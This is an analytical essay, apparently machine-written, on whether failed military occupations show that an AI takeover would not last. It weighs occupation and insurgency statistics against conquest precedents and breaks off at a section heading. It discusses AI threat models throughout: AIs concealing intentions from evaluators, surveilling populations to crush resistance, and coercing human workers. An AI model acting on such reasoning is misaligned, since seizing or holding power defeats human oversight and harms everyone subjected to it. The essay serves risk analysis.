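# Whether the frequent failure of military occupations is reassuring about AI takeover

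## The argument from failed occupations

Foreign armies that take control of a country often fail to achieve their goals, and some people conclude that an AI that seized power over humans would fail too. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this argument in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the second half of a 2023 interview with Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the risks of advanced AI. Shulman had been describing ways AI systems might overthrow the world's governments, such as hacking the computers people use to supervise them or offering technology to any country that took their side. Patel objected that the Taliban had beaten the Americans with rifles five or six decades old, and that the Vietcong, from a very poor society, had beaten them too. He suggested that these wars showed that better technology need not decide a conflict.

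The American defeat in Afghanistan is hard to dispute. According to *The Afghan Debacle*, an analysis of the war, General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the war a "strategic defeat" in Senate testimony a month after Kabul fell in August 2021. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin added that the Afghan army that the United States and its partners had trained "simply melted away".

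Shulman did not deny it either. He said both wars showed that American technology could destroy any fixed position and kill anywhere, but that the occupying forces' ethical, legal and reputational constraints made it hard for them to suppress an insurgency and the person-to-person violence that goes with it. He predicted that AI would be overwhelmingly strong at this, because it could watch every individual through the phones and cameras that people already own. He concluded that insurgency would not rescue people from an AI takeover, and that if they do prevent a takeover, they will have done so much earlier. He argued for the forecast in some detail, assuming that governments had already surrendered, but he stated the historical claim that restraint explains the two defeats without arguing for it.

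Patel partly agreed. He said the United States could have used nuclear weapons and technically won, if winning had been the only goal. He also recalled Shulman's point that conquerors spare a population because much of a territory's value lies in its people, and suggested that an AI might have no such reason. Shulman answered that disunited AIs might avoid ruinous fights with one another, but that AIs that shared an aim, and owned equipment able to rebuild industry without people, might accept almost any amount of destruction. Nearly all of his hope for humanity lay in the period before AIs seized power. He granted that AIs that revealed their intentions early would rely on large server farms that humans could find and attack. He put the chance of a forcible takeover at only one in four or one in five, partly because plotting AIs would have to keep satisfying their human evaluators throughout,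 which he thought no human coup had ever had to do.

### Terms

When political scientists count occupations, they mean control of a territory by an outside power that does not claim permanent sovereignty over it. Their counts therefore leave out empires that ruled as sovereigns, including three that held parts of Afghanistan, the stock example of a place that outsiders supposedly cannot hold. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021), a post on a military history blog, describes how the Indian Mughals, the Iranian Safavids and the Uzbek Khanate of Bukhara each controlled parts of it before the Afghans founded their own empire in the mid-1700s.

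An insurgency is sustained armed resistance by a weaker group that hides among the population, and counterinsurgency is a ruler's or occupier's effort to defeat it. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world's decisive resources and institutions against human wishes. Shulman similarly excluded futures in which humanity voluntarily gives AIs a part in running society.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and forecasters often disagree mainly about which cases to include. A few minutes before the Taliban came up, Shulman had compared AI to the conquistadors, who overthrew the Aztec empire in small bands with the help of local allies and gradually subjugated the allies as well. Patel himself had added the British East India Company,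 which played Indian kingdoms off against one another until it dominated the subcontinent. Like the occupation of Afghanistan, these are cases of technologically superior outsiders ruling far more numerous locals. A forecaster who starts from them will give AI takeover a much higher chance of success than one who starts from the occupation that ended in Kabul in 2021.

People often conflate the two stages of a takeover, seizing control and holding it against resistance. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, distinguishes them in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The essay is about war between states that command artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. Lacey expects AGI to fight the opening battles faster than any human could follow. But he writes that the loser may refuse to accept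 defeat, and for that case he cites the historian T. R. Fehrenbach's observation that an army can bomb a land forever and will still need soldiers on the ground to keep it.

The argument from failed occupations concerns only whether an AI could keep control after seizing it. Every occupation begins with a successful seizure, so the failure rate of occupations can't show how likely an AI is to gain control.

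### The argument in four steps

Patel asked a question and left it there. To reassure anyone about AI, the objection has to grow into something like this:

1. Occupiers usually fail to achieve what they want, and modern states often fail to defeat insurgents.
2. They fail from causes that would also act on an AI.
3. An AI that seized power would have to occupy, which means governing a large and unwilling human population.
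4. So an AI takeover would probably not last.

The conclusion is no stronger than its weakest premise. It also doesn't quite follow from the premises, because an occupier can fail to achieve its political aims and still stay in control for a long time.

General research on war gives some support to the claim that the causes carry over. *Deficiency of Disparity*, a study of three wars in which an outmatched power won or forced a stalemate, finds that broad measures of national power are poor predictors of how particular conflicts turn out. Doctrine, readiness, geography and the ability to project force decided the outcomes of those wars, including the one in Afghanistan. If total national power is a poor guide to who wins, total intelligence may be too. Military Strategy Magazine's *Hans Delbruck and the 2001-2021 War in Afghanistan* gives the old explanation that the weaker side wins by wearing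 down the stronger side's will to continue.

Several scholars and commentators have recently made related arguments against the idea that superintelligence brings military dominance, though they mostly have in mind a state armed with AI rather than an AI acting for itself. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. He expects the political obstacles to survive AGI and perhaps to grow, since people who suspect that a message is machine-made enemy propaganda will probably resist harder. He also doubts that superior intelligence would be enough to seize control in the first place. Competent opponents make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good share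 of its contests with them, and in Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting. If he is right about that, an AI might never seize anything it would then need to hold, but this reassurance does not depend on the record of occupations.

Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, goes further and puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. One danger he takes seriously is that states will stumble into long, bloody wars that AI then fails to win. His case rests on the claim that machines cannot supply the judgement that guides military decisions. If that claim is right, there will be no AI takeover to worry about, but if it is wrong, the essay gives readers little basis for deciding whether an AI capable of such judgement could hold territory.

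The American campaign against Iran gives the sceptics a recent example. According to Small Wars Journal, AI-assisted targeting made it possible to plan and execute more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The commentator John Feffer points out in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity* that this sophisticated technology did not bring President Trump the quick victory he wanted. The campaign is decent evidence that faster targeting does not achieve a political result, but it is weak evidence about a takeover, because the AI helped a human government find targets and a campaign of strikes is not an occupation.

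### The opposing argument

People on the other side accept that occupiers usually fail and dispute what follows from it. Their reasoning runs:

1. Human occupiers failed because of limits peculiar to them. Morality and law restrained them, their publics lost patience, and they had poor information about who was resisting.
2. An AI that had seized power would not share those limits.
3. So the failure rate of human occupiers is little or no guide to how long such an AI would hold on.

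This conclusion only removes one reason to think that an AI would lose control. Showing that the AI would keep control, or that it would be overwhelmingly good at suppressing resistance, as Shulman further claims, takes a separate argument. The opposing side's first premise is also hard to establish. If human occupiers failed from several causes at once, and even one of the important ones would also affect an AI, the record of failed occupations is still some reason to expect an AI to fail.

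Shulman and Weisiger agree about the facts, and both say that the United States had all the military power it needed. Weisiger infers that more power would not have helped, so a state with AGI would fail for the same reasons. Shulman infers that the United States lacked ruthlessness and knowledge of individuals, and that an AI would have plenty of both. Part of their disagreement arises because they are discussing different rulers. Weisiger's is a state with AGI, which still has voters, courts and allies, while Shulman's is a rogue AI, which would have none of these, at least not in the same form.

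Lacey's essay mostly supports the sceptics, but parts of it support this side. He describes AI systems as "unaffected by a sudden loss of will or confidence" and expects them to carry out a commander's intent without moral or humane considerations unless people build those in from the start. If insurgents win by wearing down the occupier's will, they would lose their main route to victory against an AI occupier of this kind. Whether a real AI would be like this is an open question, and Lacey gives little evidence that it would.

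*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* makes a related point in reply to critics who appeal to the human case. It argues that a human agent that was unified, cared nothing for the freedom and welfare of others and had enough power might well try to take control of humanity, often with terrible results. This concerns whether such an agent would try, not whether it would succeed. Still, it shows what is odd about using occupations as evidence, since the United States in Afghanistan was neither unified nor indifferent. The paper adds that if the agent is not unified, or not totally indifferent, the outcome becomes hard to predict.

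Another difference is that occupying armies are small compared with the populations they try to control. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks AIs with roughly human skills would threaten civilisation, even without superintelligence, if there were about as many of them as humans or more. His claim is about defeating humanity, but it also matters for keeping control afterwards, since AIs in that position might not lack the numbers to watch and guard people.

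Others reject the premise that an AI would have to run an occupation at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that in the future whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". A ruler that does not need human labour may not need human obedience either, and so would have no need for occupation as armies have practised it.

Ben Zweibelson, a veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan who now works for the U.S. Space Command, argues that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI. If he is right, that would weaken the argument from failed occupations, which relies on such a framework. It would also weaken confident forecasts of permanent AI rule, to the extent that they draw on human military experience.

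### Capability and goals

An older exchange on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, better explains what is wrong with asking whether an AI would be "strong enough". It began with Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). By a decisive strategic advantage he meant technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", a phrase from his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He proposed that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier, as Germany in 1939 could have beaten the world of 1910. If AI makes history run 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution did, the equivalent lead shrinks from 30 years to between 0.3 and 3 years.

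A commenter objected that the tanks of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910, because the older economy could not have supplied them. The commenter then offered Afghanistan as a real case close to the imagined 30-year gap. When the Americans invaded, most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the war with the Soviet Union, which had ended in 1989. One would have expected the invaders to have at least a local strategic advantage, but the invasion still ended in political defeat. The commenter concluded that "capability and goals can't be disentangled the way we usually assume".

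Kokotajlo disputed the German case and accepted the Afghan one, though he was unsure what it implied for AGI. The commenter was also unsure and claimed only that people should be extremely careful about the assumptions they build into such models. Kokotajlo later decided that a key argument of his post was flawed and published a revised version.

Whether an occupier is strong enough depends on its goal. The United States easily drove the Taliban out of Kabul, but it could not leave behind an army that would fight for the new government. An AI that wanted billions of people to run its economy willingly would face a task much like the second. If it only wanted nobody to interfere with its power stations, its task would be easier, and Afghanistan would be a poor guide to its prospects.

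### False comfort

Critics who call the argument false comfort mean that it uses a true statistic to support a conclusion the statistic does not bear on. For example, suppose that most swimmers who set out across the English Channel turn back. A ferry company would be foolish to plan around that figure, however many swimmers it covered, because swimmers turn back from cold and fatigue, which do not affect ferries. Shulman holds that the defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan are similarly irrelevant, because they happened for reasons that would not apply to an AI.

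The charge holds only if he is right about why the swimmers turned back. Some turn back because of storms, and a bad enough storm will also keep the ferry in port. Anyone who dismisses the swimmers' record without asking why they turned back makes the opposite mistake, and may sail in weather that the record could have shown to be dangerous.

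## What the failure rates count

Political scientists have counted failed occupations and failed campaigns against insurgents, and their numbers roughly support the argument's first premise. But the numbers are a poor measure of how often a ruler lost control of the place it ruled, which is what matters for an AI trying to keep power.

### Occupations since 1815

The main count of occupations comes from the political scientist David Edelstein's *Occupational Hazards* (2004). He went through the aftermath of every war since 1815 in a standard database, added occupations that had not followed a war, and ended up with 24 cases. He judged seven of them successes (29 percent), four mixed (17 percent) and thirteen failures (54 percent). Failures are a majority by only one case, since calling one of them mixed would reduce their share to exactly half. Edelstein admits that the codings are subjective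 and warns against reading too much into them, though he doubts that disagreement over a few marginal cases would change his conclusions.

The 24 cases are also not all independent. Eight of them resulted from the Second World War, including six of the seven successes. Edelstein attributes those six largely to a shared fear of the Soviet Union. The only other success was the allied occupation of France after Napoleon.

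Edelstein (2008) extended the list to 2007 in the book that followed. The publisher gives the new total as 26 occupations and quotes a reviewer who says that only seven succeeded. Anyone who converts this to a failure rate of 73 percent is counting every mixed case as a failure.

Neither of the wars that Patel raised seems to be in these figures. Vietnam is not on the 2004 list. Afghanistan is, along with Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq, but Edelstein labelled these four "ongoing" and left them out of the 24. The book also appears to treat them as undecided and leave them out of its 26, since adding all four to the original 24 would have made 28. Afghanistan would now count as a failure and raise the failure rate slightly.

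Edelstein counts an occupation as a success if it achieved enough of its aims to justify its cost and the benefits lasted well after the occupier left. He uses the number of troops and the length of the stay as rough indicators of cost. He has good reason to include cost, because occupiers usually don't leave until a place is stable enough to leave safely, so nearly all of them could claim some success on a laxer test.

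An occupier that never left could not meet this standard, however, because the benefits have to outlast the occupation. Israel had held the West Bank and Gaza for 37 years when the article appeared, and that occupation, like the one in Bosnia, had not ended. Edelstein nevertheless counted it among the thirteen failures, citing continuous conflict and the lack of any likely end. For someone asking whether an AI could keep power indefinitely, the lack of a likely end would be closer to a sign of success.

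### How long the failures lasted

The dates in Edelstein's appendix show how long each of the thirteen failed occupations lasted. The last column summarizes his reasons for judging each one a failure.

| Occupation | Years | Why Edelstein judged it a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt (Britain), 1882–1954 | 72 | Long and costly; provoked anti-imperialist nationalism |
| Philippines (United States), 1898–1945 | 47 | Long and costly; a major insurgency; antagonised Japan |
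| West Bank and Gaza (Israel), from 1967 | 37 by 2004 | Continuous conflict with no end in sight |
| Haiti (United States), 1915–34 | 19 | Long and costly; few benefits; Haiti stayed unstable |
| Lebanon (Israel), 1982–2000 | 18 | Long and costly; militias kept attacking Israel |
| Iraq (Britain), 1918–32 | 14 | Popular opposition forced Britain to withdraw |
| Germany (France, Britain, United States), 1918–30 | 12 | The occupiers fell out; Germany became a threat again |
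| East Austria (Soviet Union), 1945–55 | 10 | Voters rejected communism and ties with Moscow |
| Cambodia (Vietnam), 1979–89 | 10 | Peace eventually required a UN mission |
| Dominican Republic (United States), 1916–24 | 8 | Decades of authoritarian rule followed |
| Istanbul (France, Britain, Italy), 1918–23 | 5 | Popular resistance; the occupiers dropped their plan for an international city |
| Cuba (United States), 1898–1902 | 4 | The United States had to intervene again in 1906 |
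| Cuba (United States), 1906–09 | 3 | The United States had to intervene again in 1912 and 1917 |

The failed occupations lasted a median of 12 years, against 7 for the ones he judged successful. Part of the difference comes from his criteria, which count a long stay against an occupation. Even so, the failures don't appear to be mostly cases where the local population quickly threw out the occupier. In the Dominican Republic and both Cuban cases, the problems came after the Americans had left.

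The British occupation of Egypt was the longest, at 72 years. Britain sent about 30,000 troops in 1882 to protect the Suez Canal and its economic interests and to create a friendly regime. It later managed with fewer than 10,000, governing largely through Egyptian officials. By Edelstein's account, Britain kept the canal out of its rivals' hands, but he codes the case as a failure because the occupation was long and costly and fed Egyptian nationalism and, later, pan-Arabism. The 72 years somewhat overstate British control, because Britain recognised Egypt as formally independent in 1922 and afterwards drew its troops back towards the canal. By the end it held much less than the whole country, but it had kept the canal, its main objective, for far longer than most people would guess from the word "failure".

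Haiti is a clearer case of control without success. About 2,000 American troops ran the country for 19 years. Smedley Butler, a marine officer who helped administer it, described one election in which the authorities found 400 people who would vote for the approved candidate, announced the polls only five minutes before they opened, and closed them once the 400 had voted. "Our candidates always win," he said. Haitians saw such leaders as puppets, and the occupation did little for Haitian society or for relations between the two countries. Edelstein attributes the 1934 withdrawal mainly to the lack of a foreign threat that would have justified staying in a country that was getting worse.

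The United States faced a serious insurgency in the Philippines and had 70,000 troops there at the peak. It had largely defeated the insurgents by 1902 and could then reduce the garrison. Edelstein lists the campaign among the burdens that made the occupation a failure, but a dataset of insurgencies would probably record it as a win for the ruler. American control collapsed forty years later, when the Japanese army invaded.

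British Iraq fits the popular picture better. Edelstein writes that widespread popular opposition forced Britain out. That was a real loss of control, though it took 14 years and Britain had kept few troops there. Popular resistance also helped defeat the Allied plans for Istanbul. Residents do sometimes get rid of an occupier, but Edelstein's failure rate doesn't measure how often this happens.

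One of Edelstein's results seems to count against the idea that an AI with modest demands would have an easier time. He separates "security" occupations, which only try to stop a territory from becoming a threat, from "comprehensive" ones, which also try to build a political system and a working economy. Only one of the seven security occupations succeeded, compared with six of the seventeen comprehensive ones, and he cautiously suggests that ambition may help. But the samples are very small, and all six comprehensive successes date from around the start of the Cold War. Security occupations are also less modest than they sound, because the country has to remain harmless after the troops leave. France and its allies garrisoned the Rhineland, but this didn't protect them from Germany after the garrison left. A ruler that intended to keep its garrison in place would not need the country to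 stay harmless without one.

### Wars against insurgents

The claim about insurgents rests on a larger sample. *Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies that ended between 1800 and 2005. It includes only wars that killed at least 1,000 people in battle, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and in which the rebels fought as guerrillas, using small mobile groups that avoided pitched battles and sought civilian support. Lyall and Wilson started from four existing datasets and searched military encyclopedias for earlier wars. Nearly half of their cases appear in none of the four datasets.

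They sorted the outcomes from the viewpoint of the incumbent, meaning the ruler or occupier fighting the insurgents:

- A win means that the incumbent destroyed the insurgency militarily, or that the war ended without political concessions. Britain's defeat of the Boers in 1902 is an example.
- A draw means that the incumbent granted some of the rebels' demands. Djibouti's government ended a rebellion in 1994 by giving two rebel leaders seats in the cabinet.
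- A loss means that the incumbent conceded all or nearly all of the demands, for example by granting independence or giving up office. The United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan both lost in this sense.

Great Powers won almost 81 percent of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and 40 percent of those after it. Other states won 80 percent of the earlier wars and only 33 percent of the later ones, so the general record is a little worse than the Great Power figures, which people sometimes quote as the record of all states. Among the 135 wars after 1945 for which Lyall and Wilson had full data, incumbents won 45. They attribute the decline chiefly to armies that moved into vehicles and lost touch with local people, which bears on how an AI would find resisters.

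Modern Great Powers beat insurgents 40 percent of the time, but the other 60 percent includes draws as well as losses. In Djibouti, for example, a draw left the government with its capital, its army and most of its cabinet. The paper's graph of the long decline counts every draw as a loss, which suits its question about whether states can avoid concessions but exaggerates how often states fell. When the paper does record a loss, the incumbent usually gave up the territory or the government, so these losses are much better evidence about holding power than Edelstein's failures are.

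The outcomes are deliberately coded by who won politically, not by who won the battles. The example given is the Algerian independence movement, the FLN, which could be weak militarily and still win through its influence on politics in France. How much we can learn from such victories about a ruler with no domestic politics depends on how restrained that ruler is and whether it has the option to leave.

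The sample leaves out both successes and failures by rulers. Lyall and Wilson say that their 105 cases from before 1900 are surely an undercount, because some rulers wiped out rebel groups and even whole societies without leaving good records. Including those wars would raise the nineteenth-century win rate further. The threshold of 1,000 deaths also leaves out successes, such as rulers who frightened people out of rebelling or crushed a revolt in its first week. But the sample omits rulers who fell without a guerrilla war, such as the communist governments of Eastern Europe, most of which collapsed amid mass protests in 1989. Anyone asking how regimes lose control would want to include them.

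Many of these incumbents were also governments fighting on their own soil, and occupiers did worse. For wars after 1917, Lyall and Wilson estimate that being a foreign occupier reduced an incumbent's chance of victory by 59 percent, other things equal (95 percent confidence interval 27 to 86 percent). They found no such penalty in the earlier wars. If people would see an AI as the ultimate foreign occupier, the general win rate for modern states probably overstates its chances, unless something else offsets this penalty.

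### Regime change

A third group of studies looks at foreign-imposed regime change, where outsiders overthrow a government and usually help another into power, sometimes with only a short occupation or none. In *Forced to Be Free*, Monten and Downes analysed 70 such cases from the twentieth century. They found that sponsoring elections and similar reforms did little to produce democracy unless conditions in the country already favoured it, meaning a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and some past experience of representative government.

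William Nomikos challenged their coding in a published exchange (Nomikos, Downes and Monten 2013, *Correspondence*). The replication data he deposited show that he reclassified some of the 70 cases as foreign-imposed democratisation and reran the analysis. Such a dispute matters to democracy promotion but hardly at all to AI takeover, because an AI that seized power would have no obvious reason to want free elections.

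Other measures are closer to an intervener's self-interest. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Downes and O'Rourke ask whether the new government becomes more accommodating to the country that installed it, and find that regime change damages relations more often than it improves them. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) compiles the regime changes of the past two centuries and finds that they make civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely and do not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervener and its target. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an essay on a history website, says that more than 40 percent of countries have a civil war within ten years of a regime change.

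Some of the wars in the 40 percent would probably have happened without any intervention. Weak and poor states are the most exposed to imposed regime change, as a policy brief from the Belfer Center points out, and they are prone to civil war anyway. A civil war is also not always a defeat for whoever took over. In the essay's own example, Hungary in 1919, a Romanian invasion removed Béla Kun's communist government. The new regime under his successor, Miklós Horthy, then set about destroying what remained of the old one, in a terror campaign that killed roughly 5,000 supposed communists and their supporters.

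The finding about the violent removal of leaders is the most relevant to keeping power. An outsider that rules through a local leader loses its hold if someone kills or overthrows that leader, and an AI that governed through human deputies would face the same risk. The rest of this literature is about interveners who wanted a stable, friendly government that would run itself. A Cato Institute summary lists "lengthy nation-building projects" among the bad results of regime change, so here too a long stay is counted as part of the failure.

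### Conquerors who meant to stay

Edelstein's list includes only occupations in which the occupier intended from the start to leave. This excludes empires and annexations, as well as the German occupation of France in the Second World War and the Japanese conquests in Southeast Asia. He also omits the Soviet Union's control of Central and Eastern Europe after 1945, adding that it would be hard to say when those occupations ended, if not in 1989. The rule is sensible for his purposes, since he wants to explain why temporary control is so difficult. He thinks it is difficult because both sides want it over quickly, but the job takes years.

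An AI that took over the world would presumably not plan to hand it back. The closest historical parallels are the empires and annexations that the rule excludes, so the failure rate is based on cases that are less like an AI takeover. The exclusion matters a good deal, because the Soviet case alone covers several countries and more than four decades.

Adding the missing conquerors to the count would add failures too, though. Germany held France for about four years, and Japan lost its conquests in Southeast Asia almost as fast. Both occupations ended mainly because the armies of rival powers defeated the occupiers. Lyall and Wilson judge that third parties plausibly explain Germany's and Japan's wartime losses to insurgents, so they reran their analysis without those cases, and the results held. If an AI had already defeated or absorbed every rival power, it could not be defeated this way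 unless other AIs could act as rivals.

An occupier's intentions are also hard to classify before the outcome is known. Edelstein includes the Philippines, although American leaders argued fiercely about annexing them, partly because those leaders grew reluctant to stay once the insurgency had started. He excludes the French mandates in Syria and Lebanon because France approached them in an annexationist spirit. He set out to judge each occupier by its initial plans, and seems mostly to have done so. But a conqueror that gets into trouble and begins to talk about leaving starts to look as though it had always meant to leave, and a few such cases could bias a list of 24 towards failure.

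Lyall and Wilson did not ask whether the incumbent meant to stay, so their data include colonial rulers who did. Their 81 percent win rate for Great Powers before 1914 is therefore about the best available figure for how determined conquerors fared against guerrillas. It is far above Edelstein's 29 percent. But that period ended over a century ago, and intending to stay has not guaranteed success since. France, for example, governed Algeria as part of France and still left in 1962.

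### Lists of successful conquests

Writers who worry about AI takeover often start from different cases, which favor the opposite conclusion. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually commanding a thousand or so Europeans, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. None of the three had overwhelming technology, and all quarrelled with other Europeans. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning,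 so takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people tend to think.

In Mexico and Peru, the Spanish had to hold territory as well as seize it, and they outlasted the kind of resistance that occupiers face. Cortés first ruled the Aztec capital through its captive emperor. He lost the city to a revolt in 1520 and had to fight his way out, then returned with a larger alliance. In Peru a puppet ruler, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the old capital. The Spanish did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

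Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that he cherry-picked his cases. He grants that history is full of lucky conquerors, but says that three from one small region within a few decades can't all be luck. He adds that these successes weren't selected from a long list of failures, since the Aztecs and the Incas had the two biggest empires in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean for Portugal to try to conquer. He also says he had never heard of Afonso when he began writing. He needed a third example, guessed that there would be one, and looked for it.

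This answer is better than the ones in most such lists, but I don't think it is enough. It should be read instead as an answer to the charge of luck.

Someone who looks for a third story like the first two will find another success, however many expeditions failed. Some did fail, including Afonso's own assault on Aden in 1513. A fuller test would cover every Spanish and Portuguese expedition that set out to take territory in those decades, including the forgotten ones.

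How much this matters depends on what the cases are meant to show. One good example is enough to show that something is occasionally possible, and Kokotajlo mostly claims no more than that. He writes that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. Readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success, since smallpox struck Mexico during the war and Pizarro arrived in the middle of a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo first conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His best evidence that the lesson holds more widely is Afonso's victories, which involved neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso wanted only ports and did not overthrow the empires behind them.

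*Precedents for the Unprecedented* illustrates the danger that a superintelligence might seize power with a longer list of conquerors: Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese again, together with the Normans in England, the Manchus in China, the British in Australia and the East India Company in India. Its stated method is to pair each danger with cases where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm, which excludes failed conquests except by accident. Napoleon is included as a strategist whom only an enormous coalition could dislodge, but since a coalition did dislodge him, he would fit equally well on a list of conquerors who failed to hold what they took.

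## What an AI would have to hold after a takeover

An occupier has to guard the places it cares about and deal with the people who attack them. Usually it also wants the population to work, so it has to keep people fed and give them a reason to show up, and it needs local officials who will carry out its orders. The argument from failed occupations assumes that an AI would take on all of these tasks, but that would depend on what it still needed from people after it won.

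Writers on AI takeover have described very different situations, which fall roughly into five cases. A single takeover could pass through several of them.

| Case | What the AI needs from people | Which of an occupier's tasks remain |
|---|---|---|
| A. The AI still depends on human labour for power, chips and repairs | Skilled work, for years | All of them |
| B. The AI rules through human governments or allies | Obedience from a fairly small number of leaders | Keeping those leaders loyal and in office |
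| C. The AI is self-sufficient but wants land and materials | Only that they stay out of the way | Guarding its sites and clearing land it wants |
| D. The takeover leaves few or no people | Nothing | Watching for dangerous survivors, if there are any |
| E. Control passes to AI gradually and nobody experiences a conquest | Acceptance, or inattention | Those of an ordinary government, until people object |

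The premise that an AI would have to govern a large and unwilling population is plainly true only in case A. In case B, the AI leaves most of the work of governing that population to humans. In case C, people may be numerous and hostile, but the AI has no reason to govern them. In case D, hardly anyone is left, and in case E, people aren't unwilling, at least at first.

### An AI that still needs workers

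Patel asked Shulman whether an AI's reliance on global supply chains would make it easy to disrupt. Shulman thought this would help only a little if the AIs hid their intentions, because the supply chains would go on building whatever the AIs needed. The main benefit he saw was that governments could regulate a concentrated industry beforehand.

To show how much hardware an early AI might have to protect, he gave the example of a model whose weights filled 80 terabytes. The leading chips of 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so running a single copy would take at least 500 to 1,000 of them. Better software could fit many of the same abilities into smaller models, and an AI that made its own chips could design different ones. But at the start, the AI would depend heavily on large server farms that people could identify.

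Those buildings need electricity, cooling and a steady supply of replacement parts. People still mine the copper, repair the transformers and staff the chip plants. Karnofsky may be right that AIs could match humanity in numbers, but software can't replace a transformer without a robot or a person to do it. In case A the robots are too few or too clumsy, so the AI needs millions of people to keep doing their jobs for a ruler they presumably hate.

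Scholars of war long assumed that a modern population could make such an arrangement worthless to the conqueror through armed resistance, strikes, sabotage and deliberately slow work. Liberman (1996) argued against this in *Does Conquest Pay?*, a study of the German occupations of the two world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and the Soviet Union's dealings with Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. Conquest did not pay significantly in Belgium in the First World War or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and he attributed both results to the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness. He left out the cost of winning the war and of fighting off rival states, so his question is close to the one about an AI that has already won.

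Occupied France shows how much a conqueror could take. White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* puts French payments to Germany at about 37 percent of French GDP in 1941 and 55 percent in 1943. These shares may be somewhat too high, because the GDP figures miss a large black market. Over the whole occupation, the payments added up to 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP, or 147 percent including looted goods. Germany needed few troops to keep control, because the French government at Vichy cooperated and most people acquiesced.

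Liberman's cases may overstate how easily conquerors can exploit the places they take. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, points out that Liberman looked only at places where the conqueror had enough control to attempt extraction. This leaves out populations that fought hard enough to keep the invader out or deny it firm control. Brooks suspects that Britain would have been much harder to exploit than France if Germany had conquered it in the Second World War. This matters more for an AI that took over the whole world than for most conquerors, because they can avoid the difficult countries and the AI would have to run those too.

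Brooks's other main objection concerns the Soviet empire, the only one of Liberman's cases from after 1945. He cites an estimate that the empire cost the Soviet Union as much as 3 percent of its national product in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of that going to Eastern Europe. As late as 1988, a report that put the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier. East European workers seldom went on strike, and the Soviet army had to intervene on a large scale only three times, but Brooks thinks the garrisons and subsidies may explain the quiet. He calls the expense a principal reason the Soviet Union gave up the empire.

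Brooks argues persuasively that Eastern Europe was a bad investment for the Soviet Union, but the burden was roughly 2 percent of Soviet national product. An AI that could not survive without its human workers would presumably accept that burden, and a much larger one, to keep them. Like many of the failures in Edelstein's list, the Soviet case is better evidence that control is expensive than that it doesn't last.

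An AI would also need different things from workers than Germany took from France. Germany wanted general purchasing power and goods such as trucks and locomotives, and it wanted them quickly. At first it demanded 400 million francs a day, more than it could spend. It reduced the sum in 1941, then raised it to 500 million as the war in the east went badly. Meanwhile, the adult ration fell from 2,500 calories a day to a low of 1,200, and drafting workers to Germany reduced what France could produce. A country can survive four years of this, but it would be a terrible way to run a chip industry that the ruler expected to need for twenty years.

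Errors also do more harm in chipmaking than in most of the work French factories did for Germany. A truck plant whose workers deliberately work slowly still produces trucks, just fewer. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, and an error at almost any of them can ruin it. If each of 500 such steps went right 99 percent of the time, fewer than 1 percent of the chips would work. A few careful saboteurs could therefore do a lot of damage, although an AI that supervised every step closely might catch them.

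Brooks expects four economic changes to have made advanced countries less rewarding to conquer. Production is spread over more countries, firms rely more on alliances with other firms, foreign investment has become easier, and the richest economies depend more on knowledge. His argument is deductive rather than based on cases, and it concerns a state that conquers its neighbours. An AI that controlled everything would own the whole supply chain, and investors would have nowhere else to go. It would have little need for human knowledge if it knew more than the experts. The wide spread of production would still matter, though, because it gives workers in many places the power to stop the whole chain.

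The sceptics' argument is strongest in case A, where people have real leverage. It supports a forecast that the AI's rule would be difficult and inefficient, with frequent breakdowns. To forecast collapse, the sceptics would also have to show that these breakdowns would leave the AI unable to keep its own machines running.

### Ruling through people

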